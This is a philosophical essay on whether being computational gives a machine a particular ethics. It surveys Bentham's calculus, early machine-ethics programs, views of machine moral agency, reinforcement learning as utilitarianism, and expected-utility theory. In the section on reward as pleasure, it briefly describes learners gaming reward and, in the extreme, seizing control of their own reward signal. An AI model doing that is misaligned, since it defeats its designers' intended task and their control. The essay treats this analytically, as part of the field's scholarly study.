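# Does Computation Shape a Machine's Ethics?

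## What exactly is being claimed?

Machine ethics is the study of how artificial systems ought to behave toward people and one another, and of how engineers can get them to behave that way. In *Machine Ethics*, the essay collection they edited, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe the goal as giving machines ethical principles or a procedure for resolving dilemmas. On that description, the machine carries out ethics that people have chosen. Some writers go further and claim that a machine would lean toward particular moral principles because it reasons by computing, though they disagree about which ones. Some expect it to maximise welfare, some expect it to follow universal rules, and others expect it to cooperate with agents like itself. Their opponents reply that computation can serve any values.

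Computation here means turning inputs into outputs step by step through fixed operations, whatever the machine is made of. In *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives a narrower account for physical systems, in which a computing mechanism is one whose function is to generate output strings of symbols from inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* lists both brains and computers as physical systems that compute, so the word alone does not distinguish machines from people.

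### Bentham's arithmetic and the moral theories

The idea of calculating the right act is older than the computer. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1789) set out a method that amounts to a computation. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Anyone judging an act must also consider fecundity (the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow) and purity (the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not). For a group there is a seventh measure, extent, which is the number of people affected. The person judging the act starts with one of the people most directly affected, adds up the pleasures and pains the act seems likely to cause them, and strikes a balance. He or she then does the same for everyone else affected and sums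 the balances.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks Bentham's theory, the classic form of utilitarianism, into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Some concern the theory's form, such as the claim that the best act is the one with the highest total. Others concern what goes into the total, such as the claim that only pleasure and pain count, or that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. Arithmetic doesn't determine what goes into the total, since a programmer could count one person's pleasures double and compute the sum just as easily.

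We should distinguish an agent's value content, which is what its ethics directs it to protect, pursue or avoid, from the form of its reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the deliberately silly example of a theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is consequentialist in form because it looks only at consequences, but its value content is absurd. Showing that computing gives a machine a consequentialist form therefore doesn't show whether the machine will care for people or for goats.

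A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose an act. A criterion of rightness is the standard that makes the act right, whether or not anyone reasons with it. Bentham did not expect his calculation to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment". In the usual comparison, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but the golfer need not calculate forces before a shot. Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate, even though act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, give rules no place in the criterion. A utilitarian could therefore build a machine that decides by consulting rules, so how a machine decides is poor evidence of the standard behind it.

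Five theories, or families of theories, come up repeatedly in the debate.

Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts everyone's welfare equally and adds it up.

Deontology is the family of theories that require or forbid some acts even when doing otherwise would bring better results. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls Transplant, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. Deontologists typically forbid the killing, although consequentialism seems to demand it if it has no other effects.

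Kantian ethics is the form of deontology that permits only acts whose principle all rational agents could adopt together. Making a promise without intending to keep it fails this test, because nobody would believe promises if everyone did this.

Contractualism grounds morality in agreement. In Thomas Scanlon's version, the core of morality is the norms that people can justify to each other. Contractualism doesn't have to lead to deontology. The economist John Harsanyi argued that the parties to a social contract would choose utilitarianism.

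Virtue ethics starts with what kind of person one should be and treats particular choices as secondary. Under this view, honesty and courage are traits to acquire, and there is no formula for finding the right act.

### How the field began

Machine ethics took shape as a field around a symposium that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in autumn 2005. *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) reports that the symposium brought computer scientists and philosophers together to define the new field. The papers listed by AAAI (2005) show how little the participants agreed on a theory. They include one on a mobile robot "based on utilitarianism", one on deontological machine ethics, one on mechanising deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), and one on particularism, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on general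 principles.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, a working program that applies Bentham's arithmetic. For each possible act, the user enters how much pleasure or displeasure it would bring each person, and how likely that is. JEREMY scores the pleasure or displeasure from 2 to −2 and the likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two scores for each person, and adds up the products. Suppose an act would be very pleasurable for one person, with medium likelihood, and somewhat displeasurable for another, with high likelihood. The total is (2 × 0.5) + (−1 × 0.8) = 0.2, so JEREMY ranks the act above one that leaves both people as they were. The team thought a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as a person, because it does the sums strictly, can be impartial, and can go through every option.

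They started with utilitarianism because it was the clearest attempt to make ethics computable. They then rejected it as a complete ethics on moral grounds, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They turned to W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher who listed seven duties, among them keeping promises and avoiding harm. A stronger duty can override any of them, and Ross relied on intuition to settle such conflicts. The team replaced intuition with a learning program, MedEthEx, which drew a general principle from cases on which ethicists agreed.

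MedEthEx dealt with one kind of dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The dilemma involved three duties and 18 possible cases, and four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. In one of those four, a patient refuses, on religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection that would otherwise probably be fatal. The ethicists said to accept the refusal because the choice was fully the patient's own. The team also found that adding up the duties with fixed weights could not capture how they relate, so they wrote the principle in a form of logic instead.

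JEREMY and MedEthEx are modest programs, and both depend on moral judgments that people supplied. They are still useful evidence, because the same researchers put two different ethical theories into ordinary computers within a few years. They switched because of an intuition about killing, not because of anything in the machinery.

The field has since widened. In *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, written for a meeting in January 2026, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues credit the 2005 symposium with having "kick-started" machine ethics. They describe both the older work of specifying and verifying ethical behaviour and newer work on ethics that emerges by self-organisation in societies of AI systems. Nobody writes these emergent ethics down beforehand, which leaves more room for the computation to shape them.

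### Three things people call a machine's ethics

"A machine's ethics" can mean rules its designers impose, dispositions it acquires in training, or an ethics it holds as its own. A self-driving car that avoids anything resembling a pedestrian because its programmers wrote that rule has an ethics only in the first sense.

Language models get their dispositions mostly from training. In a common method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning (training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a numerical reward) pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted ratings. Designers do not write out the resulting dispositions line by line, and often cannot predict how the model will behave in a given case.

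Shang Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of what it would take for a machine to have an ethics of its own. It proposes three conditions. Moral reasoning is the capacity to derive the principles one should live by, as well as to apply principles supplied by others. Moral intentionality is intending to do what is right because of principles one has derived. Moral reflection is the capacity to examine one's own moral framework and revise it when one finds an inconsistency. Lu thinks a military drone that learns in simulation to spare field medics lacks moral reflection, because training has only taught it to collect more reward. The conditions concern what a system can do and do not require consciousness or feelings. Lu would credit a machine with its own ethics when these capacities, working together, explain its moral behaviour better than imposed rules or training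 do.

Lu supports the proposal by comparing two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through huge numbers of positions and scored them using methods designed by people. Few observers credited it with understanding chess. AlphaGo and its successors, which came to learn Go by playing against themselves, found moves that professionals later studied. Observers were more willing to say that AlphaGo had insight, and Lu thinks a machine could earn ownership of its morality in a similar way.

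The comparison between AlphaGo and Deep Blue supports less than it appears to, because AlphaGo found new ways to win at Go, but its designers set winning as the goal and that goal stayed fixed. A large part of any ethics is a view about which goals to have, and AlphaGo is no more independent than Deep Blue with respect to its goals.

Lu argues that because present language models produce moral sentences by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), they don't reason morally. This is in tension with Lu's insistence that capacities matter and the underlying process does not, since next-token prediction describes the process. By Lu's own standard, we should test a model to find out whether it can derive and revise moral principles.

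The claim that computation shapes a machine's ethics depends on what "ethics" means. If it means rules imposed on the machine, the claim is about which rules programmers find easy to write. If it means dispositions acquired in training, the claim is about what the learning process adds to the examples and ratings it is given. The claim is about where the machine's reasoning would lead only if "ethics" means an ethics of the machine's own.

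### Which feature, and how strong a claim

Writers who say that computation shapes ethics have different features of computing in mind. The broadest is computation itself. Lu, for example, suggests in passing that AI's "computational nature" may leave it without moral intuition. A more specific feature is maximising a number. Many designs give the system a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome or history so that the system can rank them. This looks much like Bentham's balance. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute refers to "the inherently algorithmic nature of Consequentialism" and cites the Andersons' work in support.

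Following rules points the other way, towards deontology. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (J. N. Hooker and Kim, 2018) starts from the view that actions rest on reasons, which gives them a conditional form (if these circumstances hold, do this) that suits machine instructions. It then derives deontological principles from what it takes for such reasons to be coherent. Another candidate is that software can be copied exactly and other agents can read its code, which might favour cooperation. The last candidate is that every real machine has limited time and memory, which might favour theories that require less calculation.

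A system can have one of these features without the others. A payroll program computes without maximising anything, and a program on a sealed chip can maximise a score while no other agent can read its code. Evidence about one feature should therefore not automatically count as evidence about another.

The claim can also vary in strength. A feature of a machine's computation might force it to follow a particular ethical theory, make it tend towards that theory, or only make the theory easier to build in. The table uses the example of maximising a number leading to utilitarianism, but the same tests apply to the other features and theories.

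| Strength | What it says | What would refute it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Every machine that maximises a number is utilitarian | One such machine with different values | Different values in machines that maximise nothing |
| Tendency | Such machines become utilitarian more often than similar machines without the feature | No difference in frequency across many machines, with comparable training and designers' aims | One machine, or a handful, with different values |
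| Ease of building | Utilitarianism takes less work to build into such machines than its rivals do | A rival theory that engineers can build in as cheaply and reliably | Machines with different values that took more work |

The necessity claim is hard to defend if it covers every machine, because a programmer can quickly write a program whose only goal is to maximise the number of goats in Texas. Its defenders need to restrict it, most naturally to machines that reason well enough to question their goals. Even the restricted claim conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any ultimate aim, however intelligent it is.

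The most modest claim, and probably the easiest to support, is that some ethical systems are easier to build into a machine than others. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* argues this for preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences, because other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise. JEREMY lends some support to this kind of argument, since its arithmetic took only a few multiplications, but the user first had to estimate everyone's pleasure, which was most of the work.

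Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that technologies make some uses easier and so more frequent. The same could be true of moral theories. If engineers kept choosing utilitarianism because it was simple to code, many machines would be utilitarian even though computing had not changed the values of any of them. To show that a feature of computation shapes a machine's ethics, an experimenter has to change that feature while holding the designers' choices and the training material constant. That comparison is at least possible when the feature is maximising a number, but not when it is computing itself, if AI means what Müller takes it to mean, an artificial computational system that shows intelligent behaviour. Every AI system then computes, and the only intelligent agents left to compare it with are animals and people.

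## If human minds also compute, what is left of the claim?

The broadest claim is that computing as such gives an agent its ethics. People are a good test of this claim because many philosophers and cognitive scientists think people compute too. According to the computational theory of mind, the mind is a computing system, and thinking consists of operations that turn some internal states into others, as the steps of a program do. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, points out in its support that artificial systems have succeeded at certain learning, reasoning and language tasks, and that computational models have been fruitful in psychology and neuroscience.

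The success of machines is the weaker evidence, because two systems can do the same job in different ways. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) describes a checkers program by A. L. Samuel that looked a few moves ahead, as people do, but scored each position with a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board. The program improved by adjusting the weights on those terms and eventually beat a human champion, but its win does not show that the champion was evaluating polynomials. Computational models in psychology and neuroscience are better evidence, since researchers can check them against human behavior and brain activity.

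The theory's plausibility also depends on what "computation" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that in the most generic sense it means processing information, which few people would deny that minds do. The classical version of the theory assumes the stricter notion of digital computation that Alan Turing defined, while other versions allow analog computation, which works with continuous quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* says the theory was orthodox for many years but has more recently come under pressure from rivals.

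Multiple realisability is the usual answer to the objection that brains and chips are too different to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines it as the contention that distinct physical kinds can realise the same kind of mental state. Pain is the classic example. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against theorists who identified each mental state with one physical-chemical state of the brain. On their view, anything that can feel pain must be capable of having the same physical-chemical state. This is unlikely, because evolution often produces similar functions by different physical means. According to the same entry, philosophers have also imagined silicon androids that could feel pain. If mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on its material, a brain and a computer could in principle carry out the same moral reasoning.

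### The shared-computation objection

These ideas lead to an objection to the broad claim:

1. Human minds compute.
2. If computing as such fixed an ethics, every mind that computes and can reason about morality would hold that ethics.
3. People who can reason about morality hold conflicting ethics. Some are utilitarians, some are Kantians, and some reject both.
4. Therefore, computing as such does not fix an ethics.

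JEREMY and MedEthEx implemented different moral theories on ordinary computers, but neither program could question its theory, so a defender of the claim can restrict it to systems that can question theirs. The argument therefore uses people, who are the clearest examples of such systems and who disagree about ethics.

A defender could reject the second premise by blaming human disagreement on bad reasoning. Lu lists framing effects and confirmation bias among the things that distort people's moral judgments, and thinks a superintelligent system could correct for them. Perhaps a mind without these faults would settle on one theory. But then the agreement would come from good reasoning rather than from computation, since people compute whether they reason well or badly.

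The third premise is also open to challenge, since people agree about a great deal. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to torture a child for fun. But people also share an evolutionary history and a need to live with one another, so their agreement is poor evidence that computation produced it.

Narrower claims survive the objection. If brains compute only in a loose or analog sense, digital computation might still have moral effects of its own. A machine's ethics might also be shaped by its being exactly copyable, having readable code or maximising a single number. Nobody can copy a person's mind exactly or read its code, and it is doubtful that people maximise a single number. But an explanation based on one of these features would not extend to computing systems that lack it.

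### Do people do more than compute?

Someone can defend the broad claim by denying that human minds only compute. If they are right, human minds are no longer a counterexample, but the claim still isn't established. They would also have to show that a mind that only computes would favour some particular ethics.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made a radical case against the computational theory in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding can't just be a matter of following such rules. The usual reply is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and that any rules a brain runs on are probably far too complicated for anyone to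 know that. Moor had earlier said that a related limit, the halting problem, seems to apply to people as well as to computers.

If Penrose is right, machines lack a kind of understanding because they compute, which is what the broad claim requires. But his argument is about mathematics, so a defender of the claim would still have to show that moral insight is beyond computation too. Even then, the conclusion would be that machines miss some moral truths, and we still wouldn't know whether they lean toward Bentham or Kant.

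The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus appealed to everyday experience in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). As Moor presents the argument, people usually take in a whole situation at once and pick out what matters, even when it is ambiguous. Moor's example is the sentence "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had", where readers catch the pun without noticing any analysis. Dreyfus concluded that all intelligent behaviour involves capacities that nobody can program. Moor replied that processes we are unaware of might still be computable. Language models have since strengthened this reply, because they can explain puns like that one by computing. Dreyfus was also wrong to think that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was "extremely unlikely".

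Dreyfus's point has a moral counterpart. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a misunderstanding of ethics. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks morality is more a matter of know-how than of rules that anyone could apply. A programmer could tell a machine not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, but the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. Adding an exception for vaccines helps only until the next unforeseen case. This is a good objection to handwritten moral rules, but a weaker one to computing in general, since a system can learn from examples to draw distinctions that nobody has written down.

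Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to these questions through ELIZA, a chatbot he wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed back into questions. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on his work, quotes him on how startled he was that people became emotionally involved with it so quickly. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished judgment from calculation. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises deciding as a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgment, which also takes in things like emotions. Weizenbaum allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

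Moor objected that "bases" could mean either the machine's inner workings or the justifications it could give, and that Weizenbaum had not shown that either must be unacceptable. A computer might conceivably support a ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. MYCIN, a medical program with more than 200 rules, could already explain its advice on which drugs to give for bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted its recommendations in 75% of cases, though it had no first-hand experience of infection. Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence, since an informed outsider can make good decisions.

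Weizenbaum attributed the gap between people and machines mostly to their different histories rather than to calculation. The AI researcher John McCarthy had read him as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer would still remain alien in some human affairs because its "socialization", the knowledge it gets from its experience of the world, must differ from a person's. This difference gives us reason to expect machines to misunderstand some human concerns, but not to expect them to adopt a particular moral theory.

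People can also calculate when they should judge. Weizenbaum's book quotes Hannah Arendt's criticism of policy-makers who "did not judge; they calculated". In a 1985 interview, quoted by Today in Science History, he made a stronger claim about machines, that computers "cannot, in principle, ask value laden questions". If that were true, a machine would have no ethics of its own, however it was trained. That claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that nobody can set a limit to a computer's intelligence, unless asking about values takes something other than intelligence.

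### Feeling, bodies and ancestry

Another response is to accept that people compute but argue that machines differ morally because of what they lack. Lu's remark that AI's "computational nature" may leave it without moral intuition is part of a longer argument of this kind, which starts from a dispute about whether moral facts exist. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that they would be too strange to exist, because they would motivate anyone who grasped them and we would need a special faculty to detect them. His opponents reply that moral facts are natural facts about human biology, psychology or social life, and that we learn about them in ordinary ways, for example through evolved feelings. Lu thinks neither account fits a machine without conscious feelings.

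Lu then argues that what counts as natural differs between people and machines. For people, natural facts include hormones, neurons firing, desires and institutions. For an AI, they include weight matrices (the tables of numbers that a network adjusts as it learns), learning algorithms and reward signals. Lu considers empathy natural for people but sees no direct analogue in AI, which lacks the necessary substrate. Programs that classify patterns in data are, in Lu's view, natural for AI and have no human counterpart. A natural basis for ethics would therefore differ for a machine.

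This comparison is uneven because Lu describes people partly by their biology but machines by their programs. Machines also have physical parts, and if the computational theory of mind is right, people also run something like programs. Human vision, for example, constantly classifies patterns. When defending the possibility of machine morality, Lu also says that neural processes and algorithms can realise the same capacity. If so, a machine should be able to have at least the functional part of empathy. If Lu means the feeling itself, we need to know why computing would exclude it, since on the computational theory human brains both compute and feel.

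Lu also expects mach, ines' ethics to differ from ours because it would have a different origin. Evolutionary theorists explain human cooperation partly by the advantages of helping relatives and returning favours, and many think that culture and biology shaped morality together. Present machines have no such ancestry. This could well make a difference, but engineers could in principle evolve machines in a simulated society where helping relatives gave them an advantage. Those machines would still be computers, but their history would be closer to ours.

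Lu says little about which principles a machine would adopt. Lu suggests that a machine might follow its principles so strictly that people would think it inflexible, and that it might be confused by a self-described deontologist who breaks a rule to prevent a disaster. Computing doesn't require this strictness, since programmers can write in exceptions, and MedEthEx already worked with duties that could override one another. Lu also allows that people and machines might agree on some moral judgments, because both could test their views against reasons and counterexamples.

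Véliz reaches a more drastic conclusion. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity and betray people just as we do, but they feel no guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms are already something like moral zombies in the tasks where they replace people. She argues that a moral agent must be able to govern itself and respond to reasons, and that a reason is something that matters to the agent. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel, so she concludes that algorithms, which can't feel, are not moral agents. If a robot carries someone's heavy groceries, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it is only following an instruction.

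Véliz also gives the real example of algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by picking out residents of the poorest areas who have, for instance, clicked on payday-loan adverts. These algorithms don't wonder whether it is wrong to prey on vulnerable people, and they can't quit and find more ethical work.

If Véliz is right, computing gives a machine no ethics of its own, not even an unusual one. What we call its values are items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. The rules and dispositions that people give the machine could still resemble utilitarianism or Kantian ethics, but the resemblance would be evidence about those people rather than the machine.

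Véliz suggests, however, that a sentient machine would probably need a body similar to ours, and that perhaps only biological bodies can be sentient. She thinks a racing heart and goose bumps are part of what makes us feel and think as we do. The obstacle to feeling would then be the machine's body or material rather than its computing. Anyone who accepts multiple realisability for pain will doubt that the material matters. Véliz admits that she can't prove algorithms don't feel, but she thinks the burden of proof is on those who say they do.

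Véliz's discussion of psychopaths supports the shared-computation objection. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can talk about moral arguments, but they show no genuine remorse or sympathy. Véliz concludes that general intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to moral agency. If human brains compute, a psychopath's brain computes as much as anyone else's, so the moral difference must have another source. The example also raises a problem for Véliz, who says that knowing what pleasure and pain are like is enough to act as a competent moral agent, because psychopaths know this too. It seems that a machine would need moral emotions as well as sentience.

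Functionalists would reply that to be a moral agent is just to act like one. Véliz doubts that algorithms will ever fully match human moral judgment, but her more important worry is that people who build and use harmful algorithms will escape blame if we treat the algorithms as agents. That's a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it isn't evidence that a machine couldn't be an agent too. Véliz also wrote that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. However, people now change a language model's answers by arguing with it. She could say that the model isn't responding to the arguments as reasons, but then her case depends entirely on the premise that only a being that feels can have reasons.

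### Celestial and organic morality

In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2017) asks whether machines should share human morality and contrasts two views of where morality comes from. On the "Celestial" view, morality is objective and applies to anything that can make reasoned choices. Plato, Kant and the 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick count as Celestials, although they disagree about what morality requires. On the "Organic" view, which Rini traces from Aristotle through David Hume and Charles Darwin to Bernard Williams, morality grows out of the nature of a particular kind of being, and other kinds of being may have different moralities.

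If the Celestial view is right, computing can't change which principles are correct, only how well a machine works them out and whether it acts on them. Rini imagines a driverless car taking two children to school when three others appear on the road ahead. The car can avoid killing the three only by swerving into a flooded ditch, where its passengers will almost certainly drown. The passengers' parents would not want it to swerve. A utilitarian Celestial would, and the car has no parental attachment to stop it from swerving. But the car lacks that attachment because it did not evolve to raise children, and a person with no relationship to any of the five could make the same calculation.

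Rini doubts that we could recognise a machine that had improved on human morality. AlphaGo's strangest move against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to some experts, but they could tell it was good because the program won. There is no agreed test like winning for moral judgments. A machine that had become morally much better than us might look like one that had gone badly wrong, and Rini expects we would shut it down.

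The Organic view leaves more room for a distinctive machine ethics. Robots probably won't get pregnant, be born, age or die naturally, so Rini expects that, left to themselves, they would care about different things. They might protect sofas as carefully as we protect babies. Robots may avoid ageing partly because they are software that engineers can copy, but a robot with a unique and perishable body would compute just as much. In her own account of the nature of robots, Rini says they would be rational agents, made deliberately by other rational agents, and would share a social world with their makers and have to justify themselves to them. Apart from being rational, these are facts about their origins and relationships.

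Rini therefore predicts different principles, but she thinks we can't know in advance what they will be. She advises treating such machines as we treat teenagers, which means arguing with them, accepting their strange choices if they can give intelligible reasons, and stepping in only when there is a risk of obvious, immediate harm. This advice makes sense only if a machine's ethics depends partly on how people raise it, because there would be little point in arguing if computing had already settled the matter.

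## Does maximising a number make a machine a consequentialist?

Some writers conclude that a machine built to maximise a score is a consequentialist, or even a utilitarian, whatever its designers intended. Their argument is based on maximising rather than on computing in general, so the objection that people also compute does not refute it.

### Reward as pleasure

Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that reinforcement learning commits its users to a form of utilitarianism. A reinforcement learner has a policy, which picks an act for each situation. It receives a reward, a number that scores the present moment, and uses a value function to estimate how much reward will follow in the long run. The learner typically tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later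 rewards count for less.

Roff thinks utilitarianism has the same logic. Both the utilitarian and the learner judge a present act by the good it will lead to. Neither can define the good as whatever is good, so each needs some other signal for it. Bentham used pleasure and pain, and the learner uses reward. The good is also external to both, since neither can decide to value something else. Roff concludes that the learner resembles a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it produces.

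She also thinks they go wrong in similar ways. A learner rewarded for one thing may damage everything else in pursuing it, much as a utilitarian may violate one person's rights for the greater good. A learner may also find a way to collect reward without doing the task its designers intended, in the extreme case by taking control of its own reward signal. Roff compares that last case to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user the best possible feelings. Someone who cared only about pleasure would plug in for life. Nozick used the machine to argue that other things matter too.

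A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, while the learner adds up only its own reward. If reward were like pleasure, the learner would be closer to an ethical egoist, who ranks outcomes by how good they are for himself. But reward doesn't have to represent anyone's good. A chess program, for example, can be rewarded for checkmate. The shared failures can also arise when a machine maximises something other than welfare. A machine that maximised the number of goats in Texas might destroy a town to make room for them, or tamper with the goat counter.

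Roff expects the reply that "utility" means one thing in mathematics and another in ethics. She answers that the mathematician Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming, which helped to make AI possible, drew on the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and that their idea of utility goes back to Bentham. She concludes that "the content of this concept is the same in both instances". The ancestry is real, but it doesn't determine what the word means now, and the modern theory applies just as well to agents who don't care about happiness. Roff's stronger claim is that whoever designs a reward function is making a moral choice. But that means the machine's values come from the designer's choice of what to reward.

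Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, predicts that future machines with human-level general intelligence would plausibly pursue ends, maximise and be impartial, as consequentialist theories require. The first two are reasonable guesses, but there is little reason to expect impartiality. In Della Foresta's example, a car careens toward a self-driving car with five occupants, and another self-driving car with one occupant can make room by driving off the road. An impartial car would do this, but Della Foresta admits that a manufacturer might prefer to sell a car that always protects its own occupant. That car could also be a maximiser, if it counted its occupant's life as worth a thousand others.

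### Can a program tell killing from letting die?

Caspar Oesterheld, who defends preference utilitarianism in the Reducing Suffering essay, says its rivals are hard to formalise because of the distinctions they draw. Non-consequentialists commonly distinguish direct from indirect consequences, what an agent does from what it allows, and what it intends from what it only foresees. Without such distinctions, killing someone would be no worse than letting someone die.

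Oesterheld doubts that anyone can define these distinctions coherently for every kind of agent. He argues that even people who call an act wrong in itself identify the act by its consequences, since lifting an arm and bending a forefinger is wrong only when the hand holds a gun and someone is in front of it. People also tend to neglect consequences far away in time, space or the chain of causes, and an AI might not think in causal chains at all. He sees the same problem in AI research, where utility and reward functions usually score states of the world. He concedes that an agent may also value an act in a particular situation, but because that value comes from the act's consequences, he takes this as a sign that deontology is a simplified, practical version of consequentialism.

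The gun example shows that we need to know some of an act's consequences to describe it as shooting someone. A deontologist can accept that description and still forbid shooting people, so the example doesn't show that only consequences matter.

Some of the distinctions can also be programmed. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated this doctrine using a formal logic that combines a standard way of reasoning about events with operators for such things as an agent's beliefs and intentions. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) that the same logic has also been used to model virtue ethics. So a programmer can specify the difference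 between intending harm and foreseeing it, at least for a machine whose plans record which step serves which goal. Oesterheld could reply that he asked for a definition that fits any agent, and a neural network may contain no such plan to inspect.

The line between doing and allowing harm is harder to draw. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a principle called No New Harm, meant to stop a machine from actively causing harm. A plan passes if it ends with no harm that was absent at the start, apart from harms that no available plan avoids. In the paper's example, a robot in a burning building can evacuate the staff, put out the fire or call the fire department, and the staff will get hurt unless it evacuates them at once. When only injuries count as harms, the principle forbids the robot to fight the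 fire first. But the fire would cause those injuries, and the robot didn't start it. Comparing the start with the end therefore doesn't separate the harm a robot does from the harm it allows, which is some support for Oesterheld. A better rule would compare the plan's outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stayed idle. That is easy to compute in a small simulated world, though people may disagree about what counts as staying idle.

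Preference utilitarianism is not easy to formalise either. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, tries it in a simple artificial world made of cells that change by a fixed rule. Any pattern of cells might be an agent with preferences. For each pattern s, he estimates how likely it is that a utility function u describes what the pattern is for, using Bayes' theorem:

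P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

The pattern's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities, and the morally best history has the highest total welfare over all patterns at all times. This definition is precise, but it depends on starting probabilities that Oesterheld calls ultimately subjective, and the total may be infinite. Doubling a utility function also doubles its weight in the total without changing the preferences it represents, a problem he largely sets aside. Formalising utilitarianism therefore also requires contestable choices.

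Oesterheld also argues, on moral grounds, that people affected by a powerful machine will care about its effects, not its intentions, just as they care about the effects of a thunderstorm. This is a reason to build consequentialist machines, but it doesn't show that machines will be consequentialist if their builders aim for something else.

One feature of his formal work also helps the other side. Its utility functions score entire histories of the world, including everything the agent did, so the agent's own lies can lower the score.

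### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann, a mathematician, and Morgenstern, an economist, asked when an agent's preferences fit this formula. In the usual modern version, the agent chooses between lotteries, which give each outcome some probability, and its preferences have to meet four conditions:

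- Completeness: given any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

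The theorem is that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale.

The theorem doesn't specify what the agent values, so the outcomes could be happy children, goats or kept promises. It also doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything, since it concerns the pattern in the agent's preferences and not how the agent arrives at them. It doesn't prove that every intelligent agent will meet its conditions.

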